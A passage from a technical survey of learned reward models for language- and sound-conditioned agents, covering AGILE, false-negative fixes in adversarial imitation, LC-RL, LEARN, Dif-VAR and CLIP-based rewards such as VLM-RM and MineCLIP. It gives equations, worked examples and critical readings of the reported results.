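The second task, GridLU-Arrangements, is closer to the method's intended use, because nobody wrote a reward for it. Its 36 instructions ask for shapes such as a line, a circle or a snake, which the agent can build anywhere and in any orientation. About 390 million states count as correct, and a program generated 100,000 of them (about 0.03%) as positive examples. Generating correct shapes is easier than writing a checker that judges every possible state, and in a real setting people could supply the examples by labelling photographs.

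Bahdanau and colleagues trained ten policies, each with its own reward model, chose the pair whose policy received the most reward from its model, and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58% of them. The rate was 92% when the grid held only the four blocks the agent needed, but 24% when it also held four blocks of another colour. In the harder episodes, the agent tended to start on the right shape and then get stuck behind the other blocks. This points to a weak policy rather than a bad reward model, but the evidence is incomplete because they did not report how often the reward model rewarded a wrong shape.

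#### A change in the rules

Bahdanau and colleagues expected the reward model to carry over to new conditions better than the policy, and their last experiment tested this. After training, they made all red squares immovable, so an agent told to put a red square next to a blue circle now had to move the circle. Success on instructions involving red squares fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy further on its rewards, which raised success to 69.3%.

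So the old reward model was useful under the new rules, and no one had to supply new examples. But practice recovered only 17 of the 46 percentage points lost, even though almost all the instructions could still be carried out. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining failures came from behavior the policy had learned under the old rules or from errors in the reward.

### Better sources of negative examples

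Żołna, Saharia, Bahdanau and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much harm the wrong labels do. They trained GAIL-style discriminators on whole episodes from BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the cells in front of it. As a diagnostic, they used the true reward to remove every successful episode from the negatives, but never gave that reward to the agent.

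Żołna and colleagues also found a fix that works without the true reward. It takes an episode in which the agent was told to fetch the yellow key and pairs it with a random other instruction, such as "go to the red ball". The pair is very likely a real failure, even if the agent did fetch the key. The hinge loss uses mismatched pairs in the same way, but here they come from the agent's own behaviour. The discriminator can spot some of these pairs from the opening view alone, for instance when the room contains no red ball, so they added a second discriminator that learns to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones.

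The table gives each method's success rate in per cent with 1/64 of the demonstrations that plain copying needs to solve the task. For the hardest task, putting one object next to another, that fraction is about 3,900 demonstrations.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object by location | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 |
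| GAIL, all agent episodes as negatives | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| GAIL, true successes removed | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 |
| Wrong instructions plus second discriminator | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |

The jump between the second and third rows comes from the labels alone. Żołna and colleagues call AGILE's filter a heuristic, but they did not include it in the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the jump the filter would produce.

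Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the agent's states should be treated as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, not as negatives. If we know the share of successes, we can subtract their expected contribution to the loss. Suppose 40% of the stored states are successes that score 0.9, and the failures score 0.2. If all the states are treated as negatives, their average loss is about 1.05. The known goal states also score 0.9, so treating one as a negative gives a loss of 2.30, and 40% of that is 0.92. Subtracting this leaves 0.13, the loss from real failures, which training then lowers. Unlike AGILE's filter, this method keeps near misses, but it needs an estimate of the share of successes, which changes as the agent learns.

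Recent robotics work often avoids the problem by labelling the failures in advance. *PAKT* (2026) trains a success classifier on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task, then freezes it before the robot starts practising. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a part that is not fully inserted, which are the examples AGILE's filter tends to discard. *WMPO* (2025) takes its negatives from failed attempts and from the earlier parts of successful ones, so the moment of success never gets a negative label.

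Recent work still trains against the agent's current behaviour. *CounterAlign* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take images and an instruction and output actions. One discriminator compares the expert's actions with the policy's own, and another learns from deliberately mismatched actions. *TAD* (2026) trains a discriminator with nearly the same loss as AGILE's to make a student policy resemble a teacher. The reward is positive when the discriminator's score exceeds 0.5, and the paper states that it measures "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success". Language-model researchers also update reward models during training because, as *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) explains, a policy's outputs can drift away from the data a fixed reward model was trained on.

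### Rewards from demonstrations

AGILE needs pictures of finished goals. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, instead used demonstrations of the whole route, ten for each task. Their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. It assumes that the expert follows a route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its return, so better routes are more likely. At each update, the program works out the best policy under the current reward and compares where that policy goes with where the expert went:

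$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\text{expert}}(s,a) - \rho_{\theta}(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s,a,g)$$

Here θ is the reward network's weights, and each ρ is a visiting frequency (not the retained share, as in AGILE). Training raises the reward where the expert spends more time than the computed policy and lowers it where the expert spends less. Computing the best policy exactly requires a full map of the environment and its rules, but only during training. Once trained, the reward network takes only the agent's view and the command as input.

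Fu and colleagues tested it in simulated houses with commands such as "go to the cup" and "move the pan to the living room". The agent's views came with every pixel already labelled by object type, which removes much of the difficulty of vision. These are the success rates in per cent, with an exact planner acting on the rewards in all rows but the first two:

| Method | Training tasks | New houses |
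|---|---|---|
| Copying the optimal policy | 40.3 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with an exact planner | 66.9 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward model fitted to the true reward | 86.1 | 65.7 |

AGILE's low result is not a fair measure of its reward model, because its policy had to learn by trial and error and never solved a task that involved moving an object. Fu and colleagues added the GAIL row for this reason. GAIL matches LC-RL on the training tasks but falls behind in new houses, which supports their argument that a discriminator learns to separate expert from agent and doesn't necessarily learn a reward that transfers. The copied policy loses about four fifths of its success, the largest share, because it has to know the way around a house it has never been in.

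But an agent in an unmapped house has no exact planner. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with DQN, a common trial-and-error algorithm, LC-RL's success rate in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%. Most of that drop is due to exploration, since even the model fitted to the true reward reached only 9.2%. With extra hints computed from the map, that model reached 57.5%, but LC-RL reached only 14.9%. LC-RL's rewards contained small, meaningless bumps. A planner ignores them because it takes the large reward at the goal into account, but an agent that hasn't found the goal yet may follow them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) later combined inverse reinforcement learning with adversarial training and reported large gains over its baselines on navigation from photographs of real buildings.

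### Language as a hint

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) addresses an easier problem, because the agent already receives a true reward of 1 for finishing the task and language only adds intermediate rewards. The agent plays Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play rarely makes progress. Online workers watched three-second clips of people playing and wrote 6,870 descriptions, such as "go left jumping once".

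The LEARN model estimates whether the agent's actions fit the description. It uses the share of time the agent has spent on each of the game's 18 actions, not the picture. If the agent has moved left for six steps out of ten and jumped for three, the shares are 0.6 and 0.3, which fits "jump over the skull while going to the left". The model trains before the agent starts, on matching pairs of descriptions and action shares and on mismatched or random pairs.

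The hint is a form of reward shaping, which rewards progress. Let φ be the probability that the actions fit the description minus the probability that they don't. The extra reward at each step is γφ(now) − φ(before), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a rise in φ from −0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.79 to the reward, and a fall back to −0.2 subtracts 0.80. An agent therefore can't gain reward by going back and forth, as it could with a false reward in a hallway. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under the true reward remains optimal with the hints.

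Across 15 tasks, agents with hints completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents without hints. Goyal and colleagues describe this as a 60% improvement, though the counts give 69%. Hints sped up learning significantly in 11 tasks and slowed it in one. The descriptions for the slowed task used the word "jump", which LEARN handled badly. The game has separate actions for jumping, jumping left and jumping right, and people tend to use the same word for all three.

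LEARN works only from actions, so it can't use a description like "go towards the ladder". It also discards the order in which things happened. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extended LEARN to video and reported more completed episodes on average on 15 tasks from the same game. *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Goyal) describes another successor, PixL2R, which compares the description with images from three cameras around a simulated robot. PixL2R's hints sped up learning even when the robot already had a detailed, hand-designed reward.

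## Rewards from spoken commands and other sounds

All the speech in the 2017 maze came from three recordings, whereas Peixin Chang and colleagues at the University of Illinois trained robots on thousands of recordings, including words, musical notes, barking dogs and jackhammers. Their first system used a hand-written reward, but four years later they had a learned reward that a robot's owner could update by showing the robot things and talking.

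### A hand-written reward for sounds

*Robot Sound Interpretation* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy that takes a sound and camera images and outputs movements, without converting the sound to text. In one task, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, drives around a simulated arena two metres square that holds a cube, a sphere, a cone and a cylinder. Each object has its own sound, so "house" might mean the cube and "dog" the sphere. In the other task, a Kuka robot arm has to hold its gripper over whichever of four identical blocks in a row the sound indicates.

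The TurtleBot's reward at each step was

$$r_t = 50\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + 20\,(|\beta_{t-1}| - |\beta_t|) + r_{\text{goal}} + r_{\text{collision}}$$

Here d is the distance to the target object and β is the angle between the target and the direction the camera faces. With distances in metres, driving 2 cm closer earns 1, and so does turning about 3 degrees toward the target. The goal term adds 2 when both the distance and the angle are within set limits, and 0.5 when only one is. The collision term subtracts 0.1 if the robot gets too close to the target and 0.3 if it gets too close to anything else.

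This reward guides the agent along the whole route but does not use the sound itself. The program already contains the identity of the object the command refers to, and the simulator supplies that object's position at every step.

The policy also needed class labels. Besides the reward, training used auxiliary losses for predicting which command a recording contained, which objects were in view and whether the target was one of them. Without the command-prediction loss, the TurtleBot's success rate fell from 92% to 13.5%, below the 19% it got by moving at random. So even this detailed reward did not teach the agent what the sounds meant, at least in the time it had. The arm's task was easier in this respect because all four blocks were always in view, and removing the same loss lowered its success rate by only 7.5 points.

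With the full method, both robots succeeded in 87–95% of tests on recordings they had not trained on, whether the commands were words, notes or noises. Success rates stayed in that range when two different sounds, such as the word "dog" and a bark, referred to the same object. Chang and colleagues also moved the policy to a real TurtleBot without further training, and it reached the right object in 9 of 10 trials for each of four words.

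The robot's performance drops when it moves somewhere new. To train it further, someone would have to keep measuring its distance and angle to the target and label the sounds and images. This is practical for an engineer with a simulator but not for a person who has just bought the robot.

### Learning the reward from triplets

In 2021 Chang, Liu and Driggs-Campbell replaced the formula with a visual-audio representation, or VAR. Like the reward model in the maze, VAR embeds images and sounds in one space and rewards the agent when the current image is similar to the command. It learns from triplets. Each triplet has an image I, a sound S⁺ with the same intent and a sound S⁻ with a different one. An intent is what a command asks for, so "Lights off" and "Switch off the lamp" share an intent. In terms of similarity, the usual triplet loss is

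$$\max\big(0,\; I \cdot S^- - I \cdot S^+ + m\big)$$

where m is the margin by which the right sound has to win. This is half of the hinge loss that Edwards and colleagues used. It compares goals for one picture and leaves out the comparison between pictures under one goal.

VAR removed the need for distances and class labels after deployment, but to adapt it to a new room, a user has to supply two sounds for every image, one that fits and one that doesn't. It is reasonable to ask someone to point a robot at a lamp and say "lamp on", but having them add something untrue each time, for hundreds of images, is odd and doubles the work.

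### Inside Dif-VAR

The next system removed the untrue sounds. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it as VAR++ in *Learning Rewards and Skills to Follow Commands*. The version published at the Conference on Robot Learning, *A Data-Efficient Visual-Audio Representation with Intuitive Fine-tuning for Voice-Controlled Robots* (2023), calls it Dif-VAR.

Sound is first converted to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a standard compact description of audio. A program cuts the recording into short frames and measures each frame's energy in a set of frequency bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. It then summarises the shape of each frame's spectrum in a few dozen numbers, the coefficients. The 2019 system represented each command as 100 frames of 40 coefficients.

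One encoder processes the image and another processes the MFCCs. A small network on top of each produces an embedding vector, z, and scales it to length 1. The dot product of any two embeddings is therefore their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. This gives the scores a fixed scale, which the maze reward lacked.

#### The supervised contrastive loss

Dif-VAR's training data consists of pairs of an image and a sound, each pair with the number of its intent. A batch of N pairs contains 2N items, counting images and sounds separately. The loss is

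$$L = -\sum_{k} \frac{1}{|P(k)|} \sum_{p \in P(k)} \log \frac{\exp(z_k \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{j \neq k} \exp(z_k \cdot z_j / \tau)}$$

The outer sum takes each item k as the anchor. P(k) is the set of all other items with the same intent, and |P(k)| is its size, so the inner sum and the fraction before it average over the anchor's matches. Inside the logarithm, the numerator grows with the similarity between the anchor and one match p. The denominator sums the same quantity over all items in the batch except the anchor. The ratio is the match's share of that total, and the loss is small when the share is large.

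Suppose the anchor is a picture of a lit lamp. The batch also holds a recording of "Lamp on", with a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, a recording of "Pause music" with 0.3 and a picture of a dark television with −0.2. Dividing each similarity by a temperature τ of 0.5 and taking the exponential gives 4.95, 1.82 and 0.67. The match's share of the total is 4.95 / 7.44, or 0.67, so this anchor adds −log 0.67, about 0.41, to the loss. Training lowers the loss by making the lamp picture more similar to "Lamp on" and less similar to the other two. With τ at 0.1, the match would have more than 99% of the total and the loss would be about 0.007. A low temperature concentrates training on mismatches that score nearly as high as the match, or higher.

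A triplet compares one image with two sounds. In a batch of 32 pairs, this loss compares each of the 64 items with the other 63, so it also brings together two photographs of the same lit lamp, or two recordings of people saying the same thing. Sounds also serve as anchors, so training now compares pictures for a fixed command, the comparison the agent depends on.

#### The empty intent

Many of a robot's camera images are unrelated to any command. Chang and colleagues included such images in the training data, as Edwards and colleagues had proposed for the hallways. When the agent sees no objects, or is so far away that it sees many at once, the program pairs the image with silence and gives it an extra label, the empty intent.

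If every embedding lay on the sphere, the irrelevant pictures would form a cluster that, wherever it was, would be closer to some commands than to others. An agent told to switch on the lamp might then get a reward of 0.3 for a blank wall. To prevent this, Dif-VAR adds a second small network to each encoder, trained to predict whether the input has any intent. If its output is below 0.5, the program replaces the embedding with a vector of zeros, at the centre of the sphere. The dot product of this vector with any command is 0, so the agent gets no reward for a blank wall.

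In simulated living rooms, moving the empty intent to the centre raised VAR++'s success rate from 65.8% to 72.4% and VAR's from 65.6% to 69.0%. Without this change, the two systems did about equally well, so the new loss by itself helped little in the original rooms. Chang and colleagues ran 50 test episodes per intent, so differences of three or four points could be chance.

The reward is set to zero only for pictures that the classifier labels irrelevant. If the classifier misses a blank wall, the wall's embedding keeps its full length and the reward can be as high as 1. Pictures of the wrong object also have full-length embeddings, and only the contrastive loss keeps their rewards low.

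An agent trained with Dif-VAR may get no reward until it is near an object, whereas the 2019 reward gave it credit for every centimetre of progress. Chang and colleagues describe this as a limitation for long tasks and suggest adding a separate bonus for exploring.

### The reward, with and without the current sound

Let v be the embedding after the empty-intent check. When the agent has the command S_g and the camera image Iₜ, its reward is

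$$r_t = v(I_t) \cdot v(S_g)$$

The reward is close to 1 when the agent's view matches the command. The policy also takes both embeddings as input, along with the image and the robot's state, such as the position of its gripper.

A second version adds another term:

$$r_t = v(I_t) \cdot v(S_g) + v(S_t) \cdot v(S_g)$$

Sₜ is a sound that accompanies the current scene. During training, the simulator plays a recording such as "Switch on the lamp" whenever the agent has a lit lamp in front of it. If the agent's command was also to switch on the lamp, the two recordings have similar embeddings and the reward rises toward 2. The policy never receives Sₜ, so the robot does not need it after training.

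This second reward trained better policies, but it requires most of the information a programmer would need to write a reward by hand. The simulator has to detect when the lamp is lit and in view so that it can play the right recording at the right moment. The label counts for VAR++ reflect this. Chang and colleagues count every annotation or measurement as a label, and training in the living rooms took 9.06 million of them. That total is consistent with 60,000 image and sound pairs plus one label for each of nine million steps of practice. The 2019 agent needed 27.06 million labels. The large savings in labels come later, in a new home, where the robot uses the first reward and nobody plays any sounds.

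### Teaching the robot a new room

To adapt Dif-VAR, a user collects images from the robot's camera and says what each one shows, for instance "this is an apple" when the robot is facing an apple. The pairs have no class labels to show which ones share an intent. The loss therefore changes only in its set of matches P(k), which now contains just the other half of the same pair. Everything else in the batch counts as a mismatch.

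This is why the user doesn't have to supply negative examples. If one pair is a lit lamp with "lamp on" and another is a dark television with "TV off", then "TV off" is a negative example for the lit lamp.

As in the maze, some of the pairs automatically treated as mismatches actually match. With five tasks, about one in five randomly chosen pairs will share the anchor's intent, so the loss will sometimes push apart two recordings of "lamp on". Chang and colleagues plotted the embeddings after this stage and found the clusters still fairly well separated, probably because the earlier training with labels had already formed them and a few hundred pairs only adjust their positions.

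After this update, the program freezes the representation and the robot practises. The robot takes one of the user's recordings at random as its command, acts, and receives a reward from its own model. Practice requires no new labels, so it can continue for as long as the robot is available.

### How well it worked

Chang and colleagues tested Dif-VAR in three kinds of environment. In Row, the earlier task, a Kuka arm faces four objects in a line, and the command gives only the position of the target. In Desk, a Franka Panda arm switches a light bulb on or off, presses a button to silence an alarm clock, or fetches a pill case, which may be inside a closed drawer. The command to silence the clock can be the sound of the alarm. In iTHOR, a simulator of furnished homes, the agent has to navigate a living room without a map and switch a floor lamp or television on or off, or find a pillow. The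 commands are full sentences from real speakers.

These are the success rates in iTHOR, in the rooms used for training but with new recordings:

| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Perfect transcription (oracle) | 79.2 |
| Dif-VAR | 76.8 |
| Speech-to-text pipeline | 66.0 |
| CLIP as the reward | 10.8 |

The pipeline transcribes speech with the recogniser Mozilla DeepSpeech, uses a second model to infer the intent from the text, and gives that intent to a policy. The oracle avoids recognition errors by using transcripts that are assumed to be correct.

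The pipeline's low score comes almost entirely from misunderstood commands. It identified 86.0% of the intents correctly. If the agent did as well as the oracle on those and failed on all the others, it would succeed in 0.86 × 79.2, or 68%, of episodes, close to the actual 66%. By the same arithmetic, a recogniser that got 97% of the intents right would match Dif-VAR's 76.8%. So Dif-VAR beat one particular recogniser, whose basic design dates from 2014, by a margin that better transcription could close. With perfect transcription, the pipeline could have beaten Dif-VAR by at most 2.4 points, the gap between Dif-VAR and the oracle.

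Results were similar on the Row task, where the arm succeeded in 99.0% of tests on single spoken words with VAR++, 97.0% with VAR, 95.5% with the 2019 agent and 85.5% with the pipeline. The pipeline had identified 87.0% of those words. A single word such as "two" gives a general recogniser no context.

#### Whether the CLIP comparison was fair

CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet, scores how well a text fits a picture. Chang and colleagues converted the spoken command to text with speech recognition and used CLIP's score as the reward. They describe CLIP as a general pretrained model and don't report training it on pictures from iTHOR.

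Dif-VAR, by contrast, was trained on 60,000 pairs from the same rooms used in the test, with labels for five tasks and an empty intent for everything else. Without this training, CLIP had to distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one in a computer-generated living room, and it had no way to set the reward for irrelevant views to zero. The 66-point gap therefore reflects several advantages, of which the use of sound instead of text may be the smallest.

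The 10.8% result is a reason for caution about using CLIP unchanged as a reward in this setting, but it is poor evidence about how well text works as a form of goal. A fairer test would train CLIP further on the same 60,000 images with written commands and give it the same check for empty scenes.

#### Adapting to new rooms

In five living rooms that it had not trained in, Dif-VAR's success rate was only 23.2%. After fine-tuning with an average of about 253 labels per room it reached 88.4%, while VAR reached 57.9%. A separate breakdown gives the success rate in per cent for different amounts of help from the user and of practice:

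| Image and sound pairs | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39.4 | 45.3 | 56.3 |
| 160 | 45.7 | 56.7 | 68.4 |
| 250 | 58.6 | 77.5 | 85.8 |

After fine-tuning, the robot scores 88.4% in new rooms, compared with 76.8% in the rooms where it first trained. The score in new rooms is higher because the robot was fine-tuned separately for each one and had only one layout to learn, whereas the 76.8% comes from a single policy used across 20 living rooms. The fair comparison is with the 23.2% the robot achieved in the same new rooms before fine-tuning. Nobody tested whether the fine-tuned robot could still manage in the first 20 rooms.

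A good part of the gain comes from practice. In one of the new rooms, VAR++ started at 26.8%. After a million steps of practice with its old reward model and no new pairs, it reached 77.6%, and with 2,400 new pairs it reached 97.2%. In a second room, practice alone raised it from 34.4% to 62.0%, and the new pairs raised it to 95.6%. As with Bahdanau and colleagues' immovable blocks, the policy improved when retrained with only the old reward model, though it did not fully recover.

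The older methods did badly in this test partly because Chang and colleagues compared methods by the number of labels they used. With 2,400 labels each, the 2019 agent and the pipeline both improved by only 5.2 points, against 65.2 for VAR++. The 2019 agent uses three labels per step of practice, to check the state of the target, measure the distance and identify the class. It therefore ran out of labels after 800 steps, while VAR++ practised for a million. Comparing methods by labels is sensible for use in a home, where nobody will be there to measure distances, but it doesn't show which method learns more from the same amount of practice.

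VAR is the better comparison, since it can also practise without labels. With 2,400 labels, VAR averaged 69.2% and VAR++ averaged 86.0%. VAR needed 5,000 labels to reach 84.7%. So the new loss helped a lot when labelled data was scarce, although it had made no clear difference in the original rooms.

Adaptation also worked when the robot's body changed. In a version of Row, Chang and colleagues altered the arm's weight, friction and motor control, and replaced three of the four blocks with a capsule, a teddy bear and a toy rabbit. VAR++ fell to 69.5% and recovered to 96.5% with 1,800 pairs and half a million steps of practice.

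A physical arm can't practise for half a million steps. In the real version of Row, the arm had to pick up a mug, a soup can, a pudding box or an orange. Success rose from 18.8% to 78.8% with 300 pairs. A breakdown by steps shows that more practice helped here too, with success rising from 40.0% after 1,100 steps to 77.5% after 2,200 (110 episodes of 20 steps).

### Raw sound or a transcript

Chang and colleagues give several reasons to avoid transcription. A speech recogniser without information about the robot's location may transcribe "move to the fridge" as "move to the feet", and DeepSpeech sometimes transcribed "Play the music" as "by the music". These errors carry over to later stages. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, and a recogniser trained on speech can't interpret other sounds, such as a doorbell.

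Their experiments most clearly support the point about other sounds. With musical notes as commands, VAR++ succeeded in 98.0% of tests with the arm and 97.5% with the TurtleBot, while the pipeline couldn't be tested on them. A sound classifier could handle doorbells and alarms alongside a speech recogniser, but someone would have to build and connect it, whereas Dif-VAR processes speech and other sounds, such as barks, in the same way.

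The argument from tone is weaker. The encoder receives tone, but in these experiments the intent of a command never depends on how the person says it. A calm "lamp on" and an angry "lamp on" have the same label, and the contrastive loss pulls their embeddings to the same place on the sphere, so the model learns to ignore tone. Using tone would require collecting pairs in which it changes what the robot should do.

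The main drawback of raw sound is the small vocabulary. The living-room agent handles five tasks, and Row has four. "Take the third object from the left" and "Bring me the second object from the right" mean the same thing in a row of four, and the model learns both simply as recordings that belong to intent number three. Nothing in its training requires it to count, so there is no reason to expect it to respond correctly to "the fifth object from the left" if the row gets longer. A model trained only on a few intents has to learn each new command from scratch, whereas a transcript can be given to a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text that "third" and "fifth" are related words.

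Another obstacle is the amount of initial data Dif-VAR needs. A user can adapt it with 150 to 300 pairs because the developers have already trained it on 25,000 to 60,000 labeled pairs for the same tasks. The tests don't cover adding a sixth task, which is probably the first thing a real owner would try.

### What followed

A few searches found no later systems that learn a reward from raw spoken goals, but they were not enough to rule one out. The most recent work in this line of research is a doctoral thesis by Chang (2024), *Towards adaptive voice-controlled robots*, which still builds on VAR and Dif-VAR.

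The closest related work uses speech to comment on behaviour instead of to state a goal. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a person talks while demonstrating how to play Atari games, and a reward network learns from the demonstrations. An extra loss compares the rewards of snippets that came with the same spoken word, such as "yes" or "no", and accounts for how similar the person's prosody (pitch, loudness and rhythm) was. Tone of voice therefore affects the reward, unlike in Dif-VAR. The extra loss improved average performance in all three games tested, though the speech came from only one demonstrator.

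Other recent work combines speech with rewards or robots but does not judge a scene against a spoken goal. *WavReward* (2025) trains a reward model that takes audio as input and scores the replies of spoken dialogue systems. *SpeechGym* (2026) trains voice agents by reinforcement learning, with rewards from an existing benchmark's programmed checks, such as whether a database ends up in the right state. The robot policy in *Listen Before Act* (2026) takes audio directly but learns from demonstrations, so it needs no reward.

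## Using pretrained image-text models as the reward

Dif-VAR needed tens of thousands of labelled pairs to cover five commands in a living room. Several groups have tried to avoid this labelling by using CLIP to compute the reward. CLIP did badly on Chang and colleagues' sound-command tasks, but rewards from a larger version of it have trained working policies on other tasks without any labelled examples of those tasks.

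### How CLIP learned to match pictures and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. To cover as many subjects as possible, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. They first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow because people describe the same picture in many different ways. A network that only had to pick out the right caption learned to recognise objects about four times as efficiently.

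Each training batch has N = 32,768 pairs. With one encoder for images and another for captions, the program computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i with every caption j, and training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction compares the true caption of image i with all the other captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction compares the true image for caption i with all the other images. This is essentially the loss that Dif-VAR uses, but here each batch contains about a billion mismatched image-caption pairs.

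CLIP learns a temperature τ during training, which Radford and colleagues kept at or above 0.01. At 0.01, a caption whose cosine similarity is only 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times (e⁵) the other's probability. Training can therefore succeed while true pairs score only slightly above mismatches. If an agent receives the raw cosine as its reward, success and failure may differ by only a few hundredths, so a little noise in the score can obscure the difference.

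The other is the choice of mismatches. The right-hand fraction compares pictures under one caption, but the pictures come from all over the internet. CLIP is therefore trained much more on distinguishing a kneeling person from a sailing boat than on distinguishing two frames of the same robot with its arms in different positions.

### One sentence as the reward

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP as the reward model without further training, a method they call VLM-RM. A person describes the goal in a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", which CLIP embeds once as a vector g. The simulator renders an image of each state, CLIP embeds the image as s, and the reward is the cosine similarity of s and g. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximize this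 reward.

The image embedding also depends on things that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the floor and the lighting. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore proposed goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second sentence to describe the scene without the goal, here just "a humanoid robot". Let b be its embedding, and let L be the straight line through b and g. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

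$$R_{\text{reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2$$

where proj_L s is the point on the line nearest to s, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to pull s toward that point. With α at 0, the formula gives back the cosine similarity, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g for vectors of length 1.

To see what the projection removes, split the gap between s and g into a distance p along the line and a distance q at right angles to it. The projection leaves p alone and shrinks q by a factor of 1 − α, so the reward equals

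$$R_{\text{reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 q^2\big)$$

In an invented example, a picture of the robot kneeling has p = 0.1 and q = 1.2, and a picture of it standing has p = 0.4 and q = 1.1. Under plain cosine similarity, the standing picture scores higher, 0.315 to 0.275, because it has a smaller q, which measures differences from the sentence that are unrelated to kneeling. With α at 0.5, only a quarter of q² counts, and the kneeling picture scores higher, 0.815 to 0.769.

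With α at 1, the reward depends only on the position along the line. This is risky because the line comes from two short sentences and may miss something important about the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treated α as a setting to tune.

### From a balancing pole to a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues first ran tests on two standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar it drives an underpowered car up a hill. CartPole normally ends the episode when the pole falls. They removed this rule because the agent would otherwise learn to keep the pole up from any positive reward, even a meaningless one.

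CLIP's reward for CartPole peaked when the pole was upright, and the agents learned the task. In MountainCar, the reward was highest in roughly the right place but uneven elsewhere, and training failed. Training succeeded after Rocamonde and colleagues gave the hill and the car realistic textures. When they also used regularization, the reward roughly followed the height of the hill. They concluded that CLIP needs images that resemble its training data.

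The main experiment used a simulated humanoid. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the agents for 10 million steps and kept the version with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One of the researchers then watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

| Pose | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100 |
| Lotus position | 100 |
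| Standing up | 100 |
| Arms raised | 100 |
| Doing the splits | 100 |
| Hands on hips | 64 |
| Standing on one leg | 0 |
| Arms crossed | 0 |

These results were impressive in 2023 because each task needed only one sentence of description, and that sentence was the first one tried. But the percentages come from the best of four runs, so they don't measure how often training works. The rater was also an author of the paper and knew which pose to look for.

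The failures fit what we know about CLIP's training. A robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is simply standing, so an agent can probably collect most of the reward by standing still. This robot may be unable to balance on one leg because its feet are round. Regularization didn't fix any of the three poses, and stronger regularization made the results worse.

The method needed no examples but required changes to the simulator. In the original environment, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. New colours and textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%.

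Model size mattered even more. The success rate for kneeling was 0% with each of three smaller CLIP models and 100% with the largest one then available to the public. Yet when Rocamonde and colleagues compared the models' rewards with human labels on a fixed set of images, agreement improved smoothly with size. The maze results showed a similar gap between retrieval accuracy and agent performance. The images came from an agent trained with the largest model, so they may include few of the states that a smaller model overrates and that an agent trained with it would seek out.

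### Teaching CLIP about Minecraft

Rocamonde and colleagues changed the simulated world to suit CLIP. A year earlier, in *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) had instead trained CLIP further on video of Minecraft, the world where their agent would act. Minecraft suited this because its players upload so much narrated video. The team trained a model called MineCLIP to match 640,000 short clips with the words spoken during them. MineCLIP embeds 16 frames at once, so it can score actions, such as milking a cow, as well as scenes. The team changed only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder and kept the rest of CLIP's weights fixed.

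MineCLIP converts raw similarities into probabilities before computing the reward. It compares the video with the goal and with other sentences, such as "hunt a cow" when the goal is "milk a cow". If P is the goal's probability among N sentences, the reward is max(P − 1/N, 0). With four sentences, a probability of 0.30 gives a reward of 0.05, and a probability of 0.25 or less gives a reward of zero. Like the projection, this comparison removes much of the irrelevant content, because a feature of the video that raises every sentence's score equally cancels out.

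Cutting off the low scores was essential. When Fan and colleagues used P itself as the reward, success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to zero, and success at milking them fell from 64.5% to 8.6%. As in the hallway problem, an agent that gets a small reward for everything has less incentive to go and find a cow.

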